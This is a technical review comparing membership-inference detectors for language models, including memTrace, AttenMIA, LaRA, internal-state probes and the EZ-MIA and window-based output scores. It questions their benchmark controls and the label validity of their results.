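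Another 650 entries describe the next-token probabilities from each layer that yields them. They include the entropy, the probability of the top token (which the researchers call confidence) and its lead over the second token. memTrace also divides the mean confidence by its standard deviation across the text, to measure how steady it is. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a ratio of 9.8, while 0.99, 0.99 and 0.42, which have the same mean, give only 3.0.

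The largest group has 705 entries and describes how widely each position spreads its attention over the text, how much of that attention goes to the most important position, how much to the token just before, and how far back it reaches on average. memTrace calculates some of these separately for every attention head, one of the units that work in parallel within a layer. The researchers expect attention to be more concentrated in memorized text.

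The remaining 299 entries include the share of near-zero values in the hidden states, the similarity between the first and last tokens' hidden states, the variation in confidence around chosen positions, and how far the running average of the hidden states moves with each new token.

A random forest then learns to predict membership from the whole list. It has 100 to 400 decision trees, with a maximum depth set between 3 and 10 questions. The researchers train a separate forest for each model and data set, using 80 percent of the labeled texts for training and the rest for testing.

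### Results on six data sets

The table gives memTrace's AUC for each model. The second column gives the lowest and highest AUC of perplexity and the zlib ratio across all seven models.

| Data set | Perplexity and zlib | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B | LLaMA-7B | GPT-Neo-1.3B | GPT-Neo-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (MIMIR) | 0.50–0.54 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
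| PubMed Central (MIMIR) | 0.49–0.52 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Hacker News (MIMIR) | 0.49–0.53 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GitHub (MIMIR) | 0.61–0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| WikiMIA | 0.58–0.65 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| BookMIA | 0.57–0.63 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

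Makhija and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.85 for these results, although the 42 figures in the table average 0.825. The most important figures are in the first three rows, where no other method in the study exceeds 0.56.

The results on WikiMIA and on BookMIA, a similar benchmark of book excerpts, are weaker evidence about internal states. On WikiMIA, the word-counting baseline of Meeus and colleagues scored higher than memTrace did with any model. ReCaLL, an output score, also matched or beat memTrace there on four of the seven models. It measures how a text's probability changes when a known non-member precedes it. The memTrace paper attributes the near-perfect scores on BookMIA to its 512-word excerpts, which give the detector more text to use. But if the random split put excerpts from the same book in both the training and test sets, the forest may just be recognizing the book.

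GitHub is the only MIMIR source in the table on which perplexity does clearly better than chance, and memTrace's lead over the best output score there is small, ranging from zero to 0.07 across models. Makhija and colleagues attribute this to the high overlap between GitHub's non-members and the training data. To test this, they repeated the experiment with non-members that share less than 20 percent of their 13-word sequences with the training data. memTrace's AUC on GitHub rose from 0.67 to 0.81 for the smallest Pythia model and from 0.77 to 0.85 for the largest. On DM Mathematics, it rose from 0.63 to 0.72 and from 0.74 to 0.77, respectively. They conclude that repetitive kinds of text may have some natural protection against detection.

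The filter also makes the remaining non-members unusual, as Duan and colleagues warned, which could produce the same increase by making them easier to tell from members. The pattern across model sizes fits this explanation slightly better, because the smallest model gained the most from the filter on both sources, though it should have memorized the least. However, it also had the most room to improve.

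### Uneven confidence, middle layers and edited copies

For every data set except GitHub, the forest relied most on the prediction features, then on attention, then on changes between layers. The prediction feature that stood out was the variation in entropy from token to token, which was greater for members than for non-members. The researchers suggest that the model recognizes a familiar text at certain points, where its predictions become extremely confident, and that its predictions are less confident in between.

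The memTrace paper justified its prediction features with the opposite expectation, that confidence would be steadier in memorized text. A forest can use a difference in either direction, so this does not affect the AUC. But the explanation based on recognition points came after the result, and the paper does not test it on new data.

When the researchers gave the forest features from only one layer at a time, it did best with the middle layers and worse with the last. They take this as support for their main argument that the model has enough context to recognize a text by the middle layers, and that the later layers turn that recognition into ordinary predictions. But the middle layers of a language model often also carry the most information about a text's content, so a forest that sorted texts by some other property could do best with those layers too.

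The researchers also tested forests on edited copies of the MIMIR texts, in which another language model had replaced about 15 percent of the words while roughly keeping the meaning. In the table, the edited copies of members count as positives.

| Source and model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Pythia-70M | 90.1 | 26.4 |
| Wikipedia, Pythia-1B | 91.0 | 14.6 |
| PubMed Central, Pythia-70M | 75.2 | 27.0 |
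| PubMed Central, Pythia-1B | 85.0 | 12.9 |

Makhija and colleagues conclude that the forest does not classify a text with similar meaning as a member. An edited article keeps its topic and most of its style, so a forest that identified members by topic should have flagged far more of the copies.

Despite its low recall, the forest may still have ranked most edited members above edited non-members. Given 1,000 of each, with Pythia-1B on Wikipedia, it would have flagged 146 members and only about 14 non-members, so most of the texts it flagged would have been members. Replacing words makes any text harder to predict, which could have pushed both groups below the forest's threshold without changing their order much. An AUC for the edited copies would show whether that happened.

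### A trained forest against single scores

As in the LUMIA study, the comparison is between a trained classifier and untrained scores, so memTrace has the advantage of both supervised training and access to internal states.

memTrace also receives some of the output information. At the last layer, entropy, confidence and the lead of the top token are all output scores. Suppose the model's entropy is 2 at every position in one text, and alternates between 0 and 4 in another. Average entropy is the same for both, and perplexity may be too, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first text and 2 in the second. If members really do have more uneven entropy, a classifier that received only the outputs might detect them just as well. The study has no such classifier. The nearest thing is the test of the last layer by itself, which still includes attention and hidden-state features.

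But supervised training alone can't explain the scores. MIA-Tuner, another method in the study, fine-tunes the model on labeled texts to classify whether a passage was in its training data, and it scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on MIMIR's Wikipedia texts. The forest must be using a signal that MIA-Tuner did not detect in the same texts.

### LLaMA and the Pile's labels

The LLaMA-7B results can help test whether memTrace is detecting a trace of training. MIMIR takes its labels from the Pile's training and test sets, so they are correct for Pythia and GPT-Neo but not for LLaMA-7B. Yet memTrace scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85 for LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News.

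Meta put together LLaMA's training data separately. About 82 percent of it came from two large collections of web pages, and the rest from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, ArXiv and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. PubMed Central and Hacker News were not sources, although the web collections may include some of their pages. The Wikipedia text came from copies of the site made between June and August 2022, and Meta trained LLaMA on it about two and a half times over. The Pile dates from 2020, so those copies should contain later versions of most of the Wikipedia articles in both parts of the Pile. LLaMA would then have trained on the "non-members" as well as the members.

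A simple calculation shows how badly the labels fit. Let a be the share of MIMIR's members that were in LLaMA's training data, and b the share of its non-members that were. Suppose a detector identifies LLaMA's training texts perfectly and responds to nothing else. It ranks a member above a non-member whenever LLaMA trained only on the member, and ties count as half. Its AUC on MIMIR's labels is

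$$a(1-b)+\tfrac12\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\tfrac12+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

If LLaMA had trained on 95 percent of each group, the AUC would be 0.5. An AUC of 0.90 on Wikipedia would require a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, for example if LLaMA had trained on 90 percent of the members and 10 percent of the non-members. The scores on PubMed Central and Hacker News would require gaps of 60 and 70 points.

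A small gap is plausible, because MIMIR's filter may make widely copied texts somewhat more common among the members, and LLaMA is more likely to have been trained on those texts. But nothing in how Meta collected its data would produce a gap of 60 to 80 points.

Makhija and colleagues included LLaMA to test whether memTrace works on a different architecture. They take its consistent results across models as a sign that all language models are open to this kind of detection. But that consistency is hard to explain if memTrace detects training. Pythia-6.9B is almost the same size as LLaMA-7B and did train on the members, yet it averages 0.853 over the three sources, compared with LLaMA's 0.850. Both GPT-Neo models also trained on the members, and both score below LLaMA on all three sources.

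Each model has its own forest, so Pythia's could be using traces of training while LLaMA's uses something else. But whatever LLaMA's forest uses is probably available from Pythia's internal states too. If it gives an AUC of about 0.85 without any help from training, traces of training have little left to explain. Most likely, memTrace mostly detects some difference between the two groups of texts, or in how the researchers' software processed them. The comparison can't prove this, because LLaMA is a stronger model with a different tokenizer, and its internal states might reflect differences between texts that Pythia's don't.

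Scores across the Pythia models support the same conclusion. Larger models generally memorize more, but from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, memTrace's AUC rises only from 0.87 to 0.89 on Wikipedia and falls from 0.89 to 0.84 on PubMed Central.

### What else the forest could be using

A difference in vocabulary is unlikely to explain memTrace's high scores, because the word-counting baseline stayed close to chance on MIMIR's Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News texts. LUMIA's AUC on Wikipedia was also only 0.570. On GitHub, where the texts visibly differ, LUMIA's AUC of 0.77 equals memTrace's score for Pythia-6.9B. The two detectors' scores are about 0.3 apart on texts where other methods score close to chance.

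LUMIA averages the hidden states over the text, which removes most information about position and length, but memTrace keeps much of it. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, its entropy at position t is log₂ t bits. Increasing the text length from 150 to 250 tokens therefore raises the head's average entropy from 5.8 bits to 6.5, and the average distance its attention reaches back from 37 tokens to 62, whether or not the model was trained on the text.

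Makhija and colleagues do not test whether length alone predicts membership. They cut texts at 512 tokens, or 1,024 for BookMIA, but MIMIR's texts have at most 200 words, so this would seldom shorten them. But a large difference in length should have helped the word-counting baseline too, since most common words appear more often in longer texts. Length could therefore contribute to memTrace's scores, but it probably doesn't explain all of them.

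Padding could also explain the high scores. The researchers processed texts in batches of 32 and padded the shorter ones with empty tokens to make the lengths in each batch equal. They say that they excluded these tokens from the features. If the padding still had some effect, and members and non-members were in separate batches, texts from the same batch would share both a label and a slight pattern in their features. A random split would put about 26 texts from each batch in the training set and six in the test set, so the forest could learn the pattern in training and recognize it in the test. This would work equally well for LLaMA and Pythia, and no baseline that uses only the text could detect it. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but processing each text separately would show whether it did.

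The EACL version reports neither a blind baseline nor a run with shuffled labels, though a shuffled run would not reveal a padding problem. A forest trained only on token counts would test whether length alone predicts the labels. The most informative control would be a model similar to Pythia in design and training that had never seen the Pile's training set.

### Related detectors

A brief literature search found no independent replication or critique of memTrace, although its code is public. Dai and colleagues cite it among work that links memorization to identifiable internal representations but do not test it.

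The closest comparison is the detector in *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026), which uses only attention. The first version is a small neural network trained on how attention patterns change from layer to layer. A second version measures how the patterns shift when the researchers delete or replace words or put an unrelated text in front. On MIMIR's Wikipedia texts, the first version scores 0.61 to 0.65 for three Pythia models, and the second scores 0.73 to 0.74. On Hacker News, the first scores 0.59 to 0.62 and the second 0.70 to 0.72.

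These scores are well below memTrace's, even though the task was probably easier. Zaree and colleagues seem to have used a more strictly filtered version of MIMIR, since perplexity reached 0.62 to 0.64 on Wikipedia in their study, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 in Makhija and colleagues'. Their detector lacks memTrace's hidden-state and prediction features, so the lower scores aren't a failed replication.

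Zaree and colleagues also ran their detector on Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, which should reduce memorization. The AUC of the stronger version of the detector changed by no more than 0.01 on either GitHub or Hacker News. They conclude that removing duplicates is not enough to protect training data from this kind of detector. But the result would be the same if the detector were responding to the texts themselves and not to memorization. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because removing duplicates reduces how often a model sees a text but leaves most members in the training data.

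## Experiments in which the researchers decide what the model was trained on

To find out whether a detector responds to training or to the texts themselves, a researcher can divide one pool of texts at random and train a model on only one half. Date, topic, length and formatting then differ between members and non-members only by chance, and a blind baseline should have an AUC of about 0.5. The researcher also has the model as it was before this training, which is a better control than a similar model from another developer.

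Chance differences between members and non-members can still matter in a small test. With 64 of each, an AUC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a detector that responds only to the texts themselves could easily score 0.56. But it would score about the same on the earlier version of the model, so comparing the two versions removes most of this error.

Researchers can rarely afford to train a large model from scratch, so they usually add the chosen texts in a short second round of training. A model trained for several passes over a few hundred texts retains far more of each than of a page that appeared once among billions. The results therefore apply best to fine-tuning and to contamination late in training.

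### The probes on released models

Dai and colleagues controlled the training in their main experiments, but they used released models for the probes described earlier, which had AUCs of 0.78 for Qwen2-7B and 0.553 and 0.605 for Tulu 3. The texts for Qwen2-7B came from a benchmark called WikiMIA-2024-Hard. Those for Tulu 3 came from Aya, a set of multilingual instructions, and WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations.

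Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) built this benchmark in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. They paired the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles from the end of 2016 with versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later. They kept only pairs that differed substantially in wording and were within 20 percent of each other in length, then sampled 1,000 of them. Members and non-members therefore have the same topics, unlike those in the original WikiMIA, but they still differ in date, so a newer summary may mention a recent election or a living person's latest job.

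Dai and colleagues did not report results for output scores alongside these probes, but Hallinan and colleagues tested several such scores on WikiMIA-2024-Hard, using the LLaMA models. They also tested their own method, which needs only generated text. It gives the model the first half of a passage, samples 50 continuations, and measures how much of the true second half the closest continuation reproduces. The table gives the AUCs.

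| Model | Loss | zlib ratio | Min-K% | Overlap with generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The probe's 0.78 is much higher than any of these, but it comes from a different model and from a classifier that learned from labeled examples. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.506 on the same benchmark. Output scores evidently perform poorly on this benchmark, but the probe's lead could come from the difference in dates.

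The comparison is even less clear for the Tülu 3 probes. Hallinan and colleagues found AUCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for plain loss on seven models from the earlier Tülu families, far above the probe's 0.553 and 0.605. But in that study the non-members came from instruction datasets that the developers had left out of the training mix, so members and non-members differed in source.

### What a hidden state contains and what the model exposes

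In the controlled experiments, Dai and colleagues mostly replaced membership probes with a measure of how well the hidden states predict a text's true next token. They tested whether training improves this prediction more for members than for non-members.

They took the hidden state just before each token and read it in two ways. A linear probe, trained on other problems from the same set, predicts the token from the hidden state at layer ℓ. The logit lens makes the same prediction with the model's own output matrix. Both are compared with a null predictor, which ignores the hidden state and uses only how often each token occurs. The two measures are

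$$D(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}(y_i)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}^{(\ell)}(y_i)\big],\qquad U(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}(y_i)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}}^{(\ell)}(y_i)\big]$$

where y_i is the true token and each 𝓛 is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gives it. D, the decodable information, is what a trained probe can recover. U, the used information, is what the model's output matrix exposes at that layer.

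Suppose a token makes up 1 percent of the text, the probe gives it a probability of 0.20 and the logit lens gives it 0.05. The loss is 4.61 using the token's frequency, 1.61 using the probe and 3.00 using the logit lens. D is then 3.00 and U is 1.61, so the hidden state contains information about the token that the output matrix doesn't yet expose.

Before any added training, D was positive from the early layers, while U started below zero and caught up in later layers. At the last layer, U is the null loss minus the model's own log-loss, apart from a restriction to tokens that occur in the test set, so an ordinary output score can detect a change in U there.

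The researchers also tried the tuned lens, which fits a translation for each layer, and rejected it. At layer 0, where the hidden state should contain little evidence of membership, the tuned lens produced a difference of 0.196 between members and non-members, compared with 0.005 at the last layer. The researchers attribute the early difference to the fitted translation, which learns from the model's final predictions.

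To isolate the effect of training, they calculate the difference-in-differences for each measure X, where ΔX is its change during training:

$$\mathrm{DiD}[X]=\overline{\Delta X}_{\text{members}}-\overline{\Delta X}_{\text{non-members}}$$

For example, suppose training lowers the average U from 3.0 to 2.9 for members and from 3.2 to 2.8 for non-members. The difference-in-differences is −0.1 − (−0.4) = +0.3. Comparing the two groups only after training would give just 0.1, because the members happened to be harder to predict at the start. Looking only at the members would suggest that training had made them less familiar.

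### Fine-tuning and attacks that train the model further

Dai and colleagues applied these measures to Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, using two sets of competition problems. They split Olympia Math at random into members and non-members. For AIME, they had 30 problems for each year from 2021 to 2025 and used 120 as members and 30 as non-members, which suggests that all the non-members came from one year. The difference-in-differences cancels any fixed difference between the years, but problems from different years might also respond differently to training.

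Ordinary fine-tuning on the members raised both measures more for members than for non-members, and the difference grew with the number of passes.

ADRA, the reinforcement-learning attack mentioned earlier, rewards a suspect model for reconstructing candidate texts, on the idea that members should be easier for it to reconstruct. A variant, ADRA+, also uses each text's Min-K%++ score as an initial guess about membership. These attacks lowered U by up to 0.83 in the later layers, while D changed by no more than about 0.10 in any of the trained models. ADRA+ reduced U less for members, by 0.18 on AIME and 0.20 on Olympia Math at the last layer, and D showed no comparable difference.

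This suggests that the attack changes how the model uses information it already has, and that the trace of membership appears in its outputs. ADRA+ rewards outputs and starts from an output score, which makes the result less surprising. The effect was weaker on WikiMIA-2024-Hard, where that score performs close to chance. D is only a lower bound on the information in the hidden states, so a better probe might find a difference that the linear probe missed.

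To find where the effect arises, Dai and colleagues ran the original and attacked models on the same text and swapped their hidden states at one layer. If the effect is already present at that layer, it should move with the hidden states. At layer 8, it mostly stayed with the later layers of the attacked model. At layer 20, it moved with the hidden states on Olympia Math, but the result on AIME was inconclusive. A detector that reads the middle layers might therefore find the effect before the output step, although the experiment doesn't show that the outputs lose it.

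### A direct probe on randomly divided problems

An appendix to the study includes a logistic regression trained to detect whether an individual text was in the training data, which D and U do not do. Its inputs were the model's hidden states on Olympia Math problems. The researchers used the average hidden state and the last token's hidden state at each layer, reduced them to 30 dimensions, and removed the effect of length.

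The probe's AUC ranged from 0.29 to 0.55 across layers before fine-tuning and from 0.30 to 0.55 afterward, so training the model on the members produced no visible improvement. The fine-tuned model's loss, which required no labeled examples, had an AUC of 0.61 on the same task.

This is close to the comparison that most studies of internal detectors lack, and the output score did better. But each draw contained only 32 members and 32 non-members, so an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.07, and one draw could not reliably distinguish 0.61 from guessing. The probe's score of 0.29 on a model that hadn't yet trained on the members also suggests that the results are unstable. Dai and colleagues conclude that AUCs are too insensitive at this scale, and they infer nothing from the probe about the reinforcement-learning attacks.

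Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning does leave a difference between members' and non-members' hidden states that a linear probe could detect. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state of non-members from that of members and repeated this on resampled texts. After fine-tuning, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. After the reinforcement-learning attacks, the average was 0.44 to 0.54, about what resampling would give if the groups had no real difference, because every resample reflects the same chance difference between them. A linear probe should be able to use a direction as stable as the one found after fine-tuning, so the direct probe may have failed because it had too few texts.

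### Contamination during reinforcement learning

Developers often train models on math problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that end in the correct answer. If test questions get into this training, the model trains on them without reference solutions.

Dai and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2-7B and MATH-500. They chose questions that the model solved in some but not all of 32 attempts, used 64 as members and kept 64 out of training. They mixed the members with 576 other problems and trained the model on this mix for two passes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the members for one pass and for two. The table gives the AUCs of two output scores, computed on the reference solutions.

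| Model | Loss | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.491 | 0.492 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.908 | 0.916 |
| Reinforcement learning, one pass | 0.493 | 0.490 |
| Reinforcement learning, two passes | 0.494 | 0.500 |

The original model's score of 0.491 confirms that the two groups were equally predictable at the start. Fine-tuning then made the members easy to identify, although the texts being compared stayed the same. The score rose by 0.417 after two passes (95 percent interval 0.335 to 0.508).

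Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on the training problems from 54.9 percent in the first pass to 71.8 percent in the second. It also raised the model's log-loss on the members' reference solutions by 0.56, but the loss on the non-members' solutions rose by the same amount, to within 0.01. The training rewarded solutions the model wrote itself, which moved it away from the reference wording for every question.

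The internal measures followed the same pattern. At the last layer, U fell by 0.53, compared with 0.13 after fine-tuning, but it fell nearly as much for non-members as for members. In the deep layers, the difference-in-differences was only +0.002 for D and +0.028 for U, compared with +0.042 and +0.182 after fine-tuning. Even after fine-tuning, the trace was about four times as large in what the model exposed (U) as in what the linear probe could recover (D).

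The model's answers showed a small effect of membership. Its average accuracy rose from 14.1 to 17.0 percent on the members and fell from 13.2 to 8.8 percent on the non-members. The resulting gap of 8.2 points has an interval from 0.8 to 15.9, so the true gap could be quite small. Loss, D and U all concern the reference solution, which was not used in training. A detector that examined the model's response to the question might find more evidence of membership.

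### LaRA's evidence for an internal trace

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) claim in *LaRA* that a detector built on a model's hidden states can find the questions it was trained on better than output probabilities can. They argue that reinforcement learning makes a model unusually sensitive to missing information in those questions and unusually insensitive to changes in their wording. LaRA checks the hidden states for both effects, without training a classifier.

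Another language model first writes several questions similar to the one under test, and then a version of each with key information blanked out. LaRA averages the hidden states over each text at every layer. If S₀ is the distance between the original question's average and that of its blanked version, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same distance for the similar questions, the first measure is

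$$\mathrm{RSM}_\ell=\frac{S_0-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the similar questions shift by 4, 5 and 6 and the original shifts by 8, the measure is 3. A second measure is whether the original shifts in the same direction as the others, and a third is how much paraphrases of the blanked question differ from one another. LaRA standardizes the three measures against clean questions and averages them over all layers.

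The main test used three models with published reinforcement-learning data (Eurus, LIMR and Olmo). For each model, Gwak and colleagues used 30 olympiad-level problems from the training set as members and the 30 problems of AIME 2026 as non-members. In a second test, they trained Eurus and LIMR further, using two benchmarks, KK and SAT, and drew members and non-members from the same source. Self-Critique is an output score designed for reinforcement learning and based on unusually uniform reasoning in the model's responses. Where the table gives a pair of AUCs, the first is for one pass of training and the second is for two.

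| Test and model | LaRA | Self-Critique | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, Eurus | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Main test, LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Main test, Olmo | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| KK, Eurus | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.66, 0.62 | – |
| SAT, Eurus | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.60 | – |
| KK, LIMR | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.46, 0.52 | – |
| SAT, LIMR | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.53, 0.48 | – |

The main test gives little support to the claim that LaRA consistently outperforms output scores, since LaRA trails two of those scores on Eurus. The test's non-members are also newer and harder than its members. Before reinforcement learning, the base model from which Eurus was developed solved 26.7 percent of the members within five attempts, but only 3.3 percent of the non-members. One published example of a member asks by what percentage $8.50 exceeds $5.50, which is much easier than an AIME problem.

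The same-source tests are much better evidence, particularly for LIMR. With about 30 texts per class, an AUC of 0.80 is about five standard errors above chance. The tests are weaker as a comparison with output-based scores, because Self-Critique is the only one they include. In the main test on LIMR, Self-Critique did worse than guessing. Perplexity reached 0.73, the closest of the output scores to LaRA, but the same-source test left it out.

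The two detectors apparently didn't score the same texts either. Self-Critique's true-positive rates on KK and SAT are multiples of 1/30, as expected with 30 members. LaRA's rates for Eurus are multiples of 1/26 (for example, 0.192 is 5/26), and its rates for LIMR fit 23 or 25 members. LaRA's evaluation seems to have left out some members, perhaps because the other language model failed to produce usable variants of them.

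The result reported for the second measure, direction, also seems inconsistent with the published formula, in which a high value is a sign of contamination. An appendix reports that contaminated questions in LIMR had lower values than clean ones, by around one standard deviation. Used as the formula specifies, the measure would then have an AUC of roughly 0.24, yet Gwak and colleagues report 0.71. The figures would be compatible if the score counted both unusually high and unusually low values as signs of contamination, or if the researchers reversed the sign. Choosing the sign using the same 60 texts on which the measure was tested would inflate the result.

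LaRA's same-source results conflict with those of Dai and colleagues, who found almost no internal trace of membership after similar training. Both results could be correct, and they may differ partly because LaRA examines the hidden states of the question, which the model saw in training, while D and U concern the tokens of a solution it didn't see.

The amount of training makes LaRA's result harder to accept. Gwak and colleagues' standard procedure uses 1,000 problems in batches of 128, or about eight batches per pass, at a very low learning rate. If they trained on KK and SAT in the same way, LIMR reached an AUC of about 0.80 after eight batches and did not improve with eight more. A difference that existed before training would produce the same pattern. Eurus improved with the second pass, by 0.08 on KK and 0.07 on SAT, but these gains are close to the sampling error.

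Running LaRA on the same questions before the extra training would settle this. If its AUC were near 0.5 then, LaRA's results would be the best evidence for an internal trace that loss does not detect. Running LaRA on Dai and colleagues' 128 MATH-500 questions, before and after reinforcement learning, would test the conflict directly.

### Stronger output scores for fine-tuned models

After fine-tuning, the outputs contain a clear trace of membership, and average loss is a poor way to extract it. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Their method, EZ-MIA, compares the probability of the true token with its probability under the original model. For each such position t in the set E, let δ_t be the increase in the token's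 log-probability. The score is the total increase divided by the total decrease:

$$\mathrm{EZ}(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\in E}\max(\delta_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in E}\max(-\delta_t,0)}$$

If a text has three wrong predictions with changes of +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, its score is 0.9/0.3, or 3. A high score suggests that the model was trained on the text.

Wrong predictions help distinguish members from non-members because each training step pushes up the true token's score in proportion to one minus its probability. A token with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.10 gets a push of 0.90. Only members receive that push directly. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the true token's rank improved at 69.1 percent of the members' wrong predictions and 51.8 percent of the non-members'. At correct predictions, the gap between the groups was only 4.3 percentage points.

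Ilić and colleagues tested the score with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members per data set. They fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters and fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights. The table gives the AUCs for both models.

| Data and model | Loss | zlib ratio | Comparison with original model's loss | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.810 | 0.984 |
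| AG News, GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.740 | 0.773 | 0.950 |
| XSum, GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.961 | 0.993 |
| WikiText, Llama 2 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.623 | 0.771 |
| AG News, Llama 2 | 0.691 | 0.686 | 0.844 | 0.961 |
| XSum, Llama 2 | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.799 | 0.840 |

Over these six cases and three others, EZ-MIA's average lead over plain loss is 0.25. Simply comparing the model's loss with the original model's already gives a lead of 0.13, so about half of EZ-MIA's lead comes from having the original model. The gain is larger at low false-positive rates. On WikiText with GPT-2, EZ-MIA found 66.3 percent of the members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while loss found 4.1 percent.

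The fine-tuning method matters as much as the detector. On XSum, EZ-MIA's AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.553 for GPT-2 and from 0.999 to 0.840 for Llama 2 when the researchers used LoRA instead of training every parameter. An internal detector tested on a fully fine-tuned model could therefore look far better than an output score tested on a LoRA model, even if the detector used less of the available evidence.

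Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, also replace the average, for a different reason. When they fine-tuned Pythia on educational texts, the largest improvements came on specialist vocabulary and were about as common in non-members as in members. A few such words can dominate a text's average. Their method slides a window of w tokens over the text and counts how often fine-tuning reduced the total loss inside it. If r_j is the reduction in the loss on token j of a text with n tokens, the score is the share of windows with a positive total:

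$$T(w)=\frac{\text{number of windows with } r_i+r_{i+1}+\dots+r_{i+w-1}>0}{n-w+1}$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the loss on four consecutive tokens of a non-member by 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and lowers it on the next token, a technical term, by 3.0. The average reduction over the five tokens is 0.44, which looks like evidence of membership. But only one of the four overlapping two-token windows shows a reduction, so the score for that window size is 0.25. The full method averages the scores from several window sizes, most of them small.

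Across 11 data sets, the window method had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of 13 earlier attacks, so its average lead over plain loss should be at least 0.085. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it raised the share of members found from 5.2 to 14.6 percent. Chen and colleagues found the clearest difference between members and non-members at tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the original did. Members had fewer tokens whose predictions had become much worse, a difference that is easy to miss in an average.

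Neither Dai and colleagues nor Gwak and colleagues compare internal signals with EZ-MIA or the window method, although both had the original models that these methods need. The closest equivalent using internal states would be a probe trained on how a text's hidden states change between the original and fine-tuned models. Beating average loss would be weak evidence for such a probe, because token-by-token output scores already do so by a wide margin without labeled texts. No one has tested the strongest internal or output-based detectors after reinforcement learning, where average loss rose equally for members and non-members.
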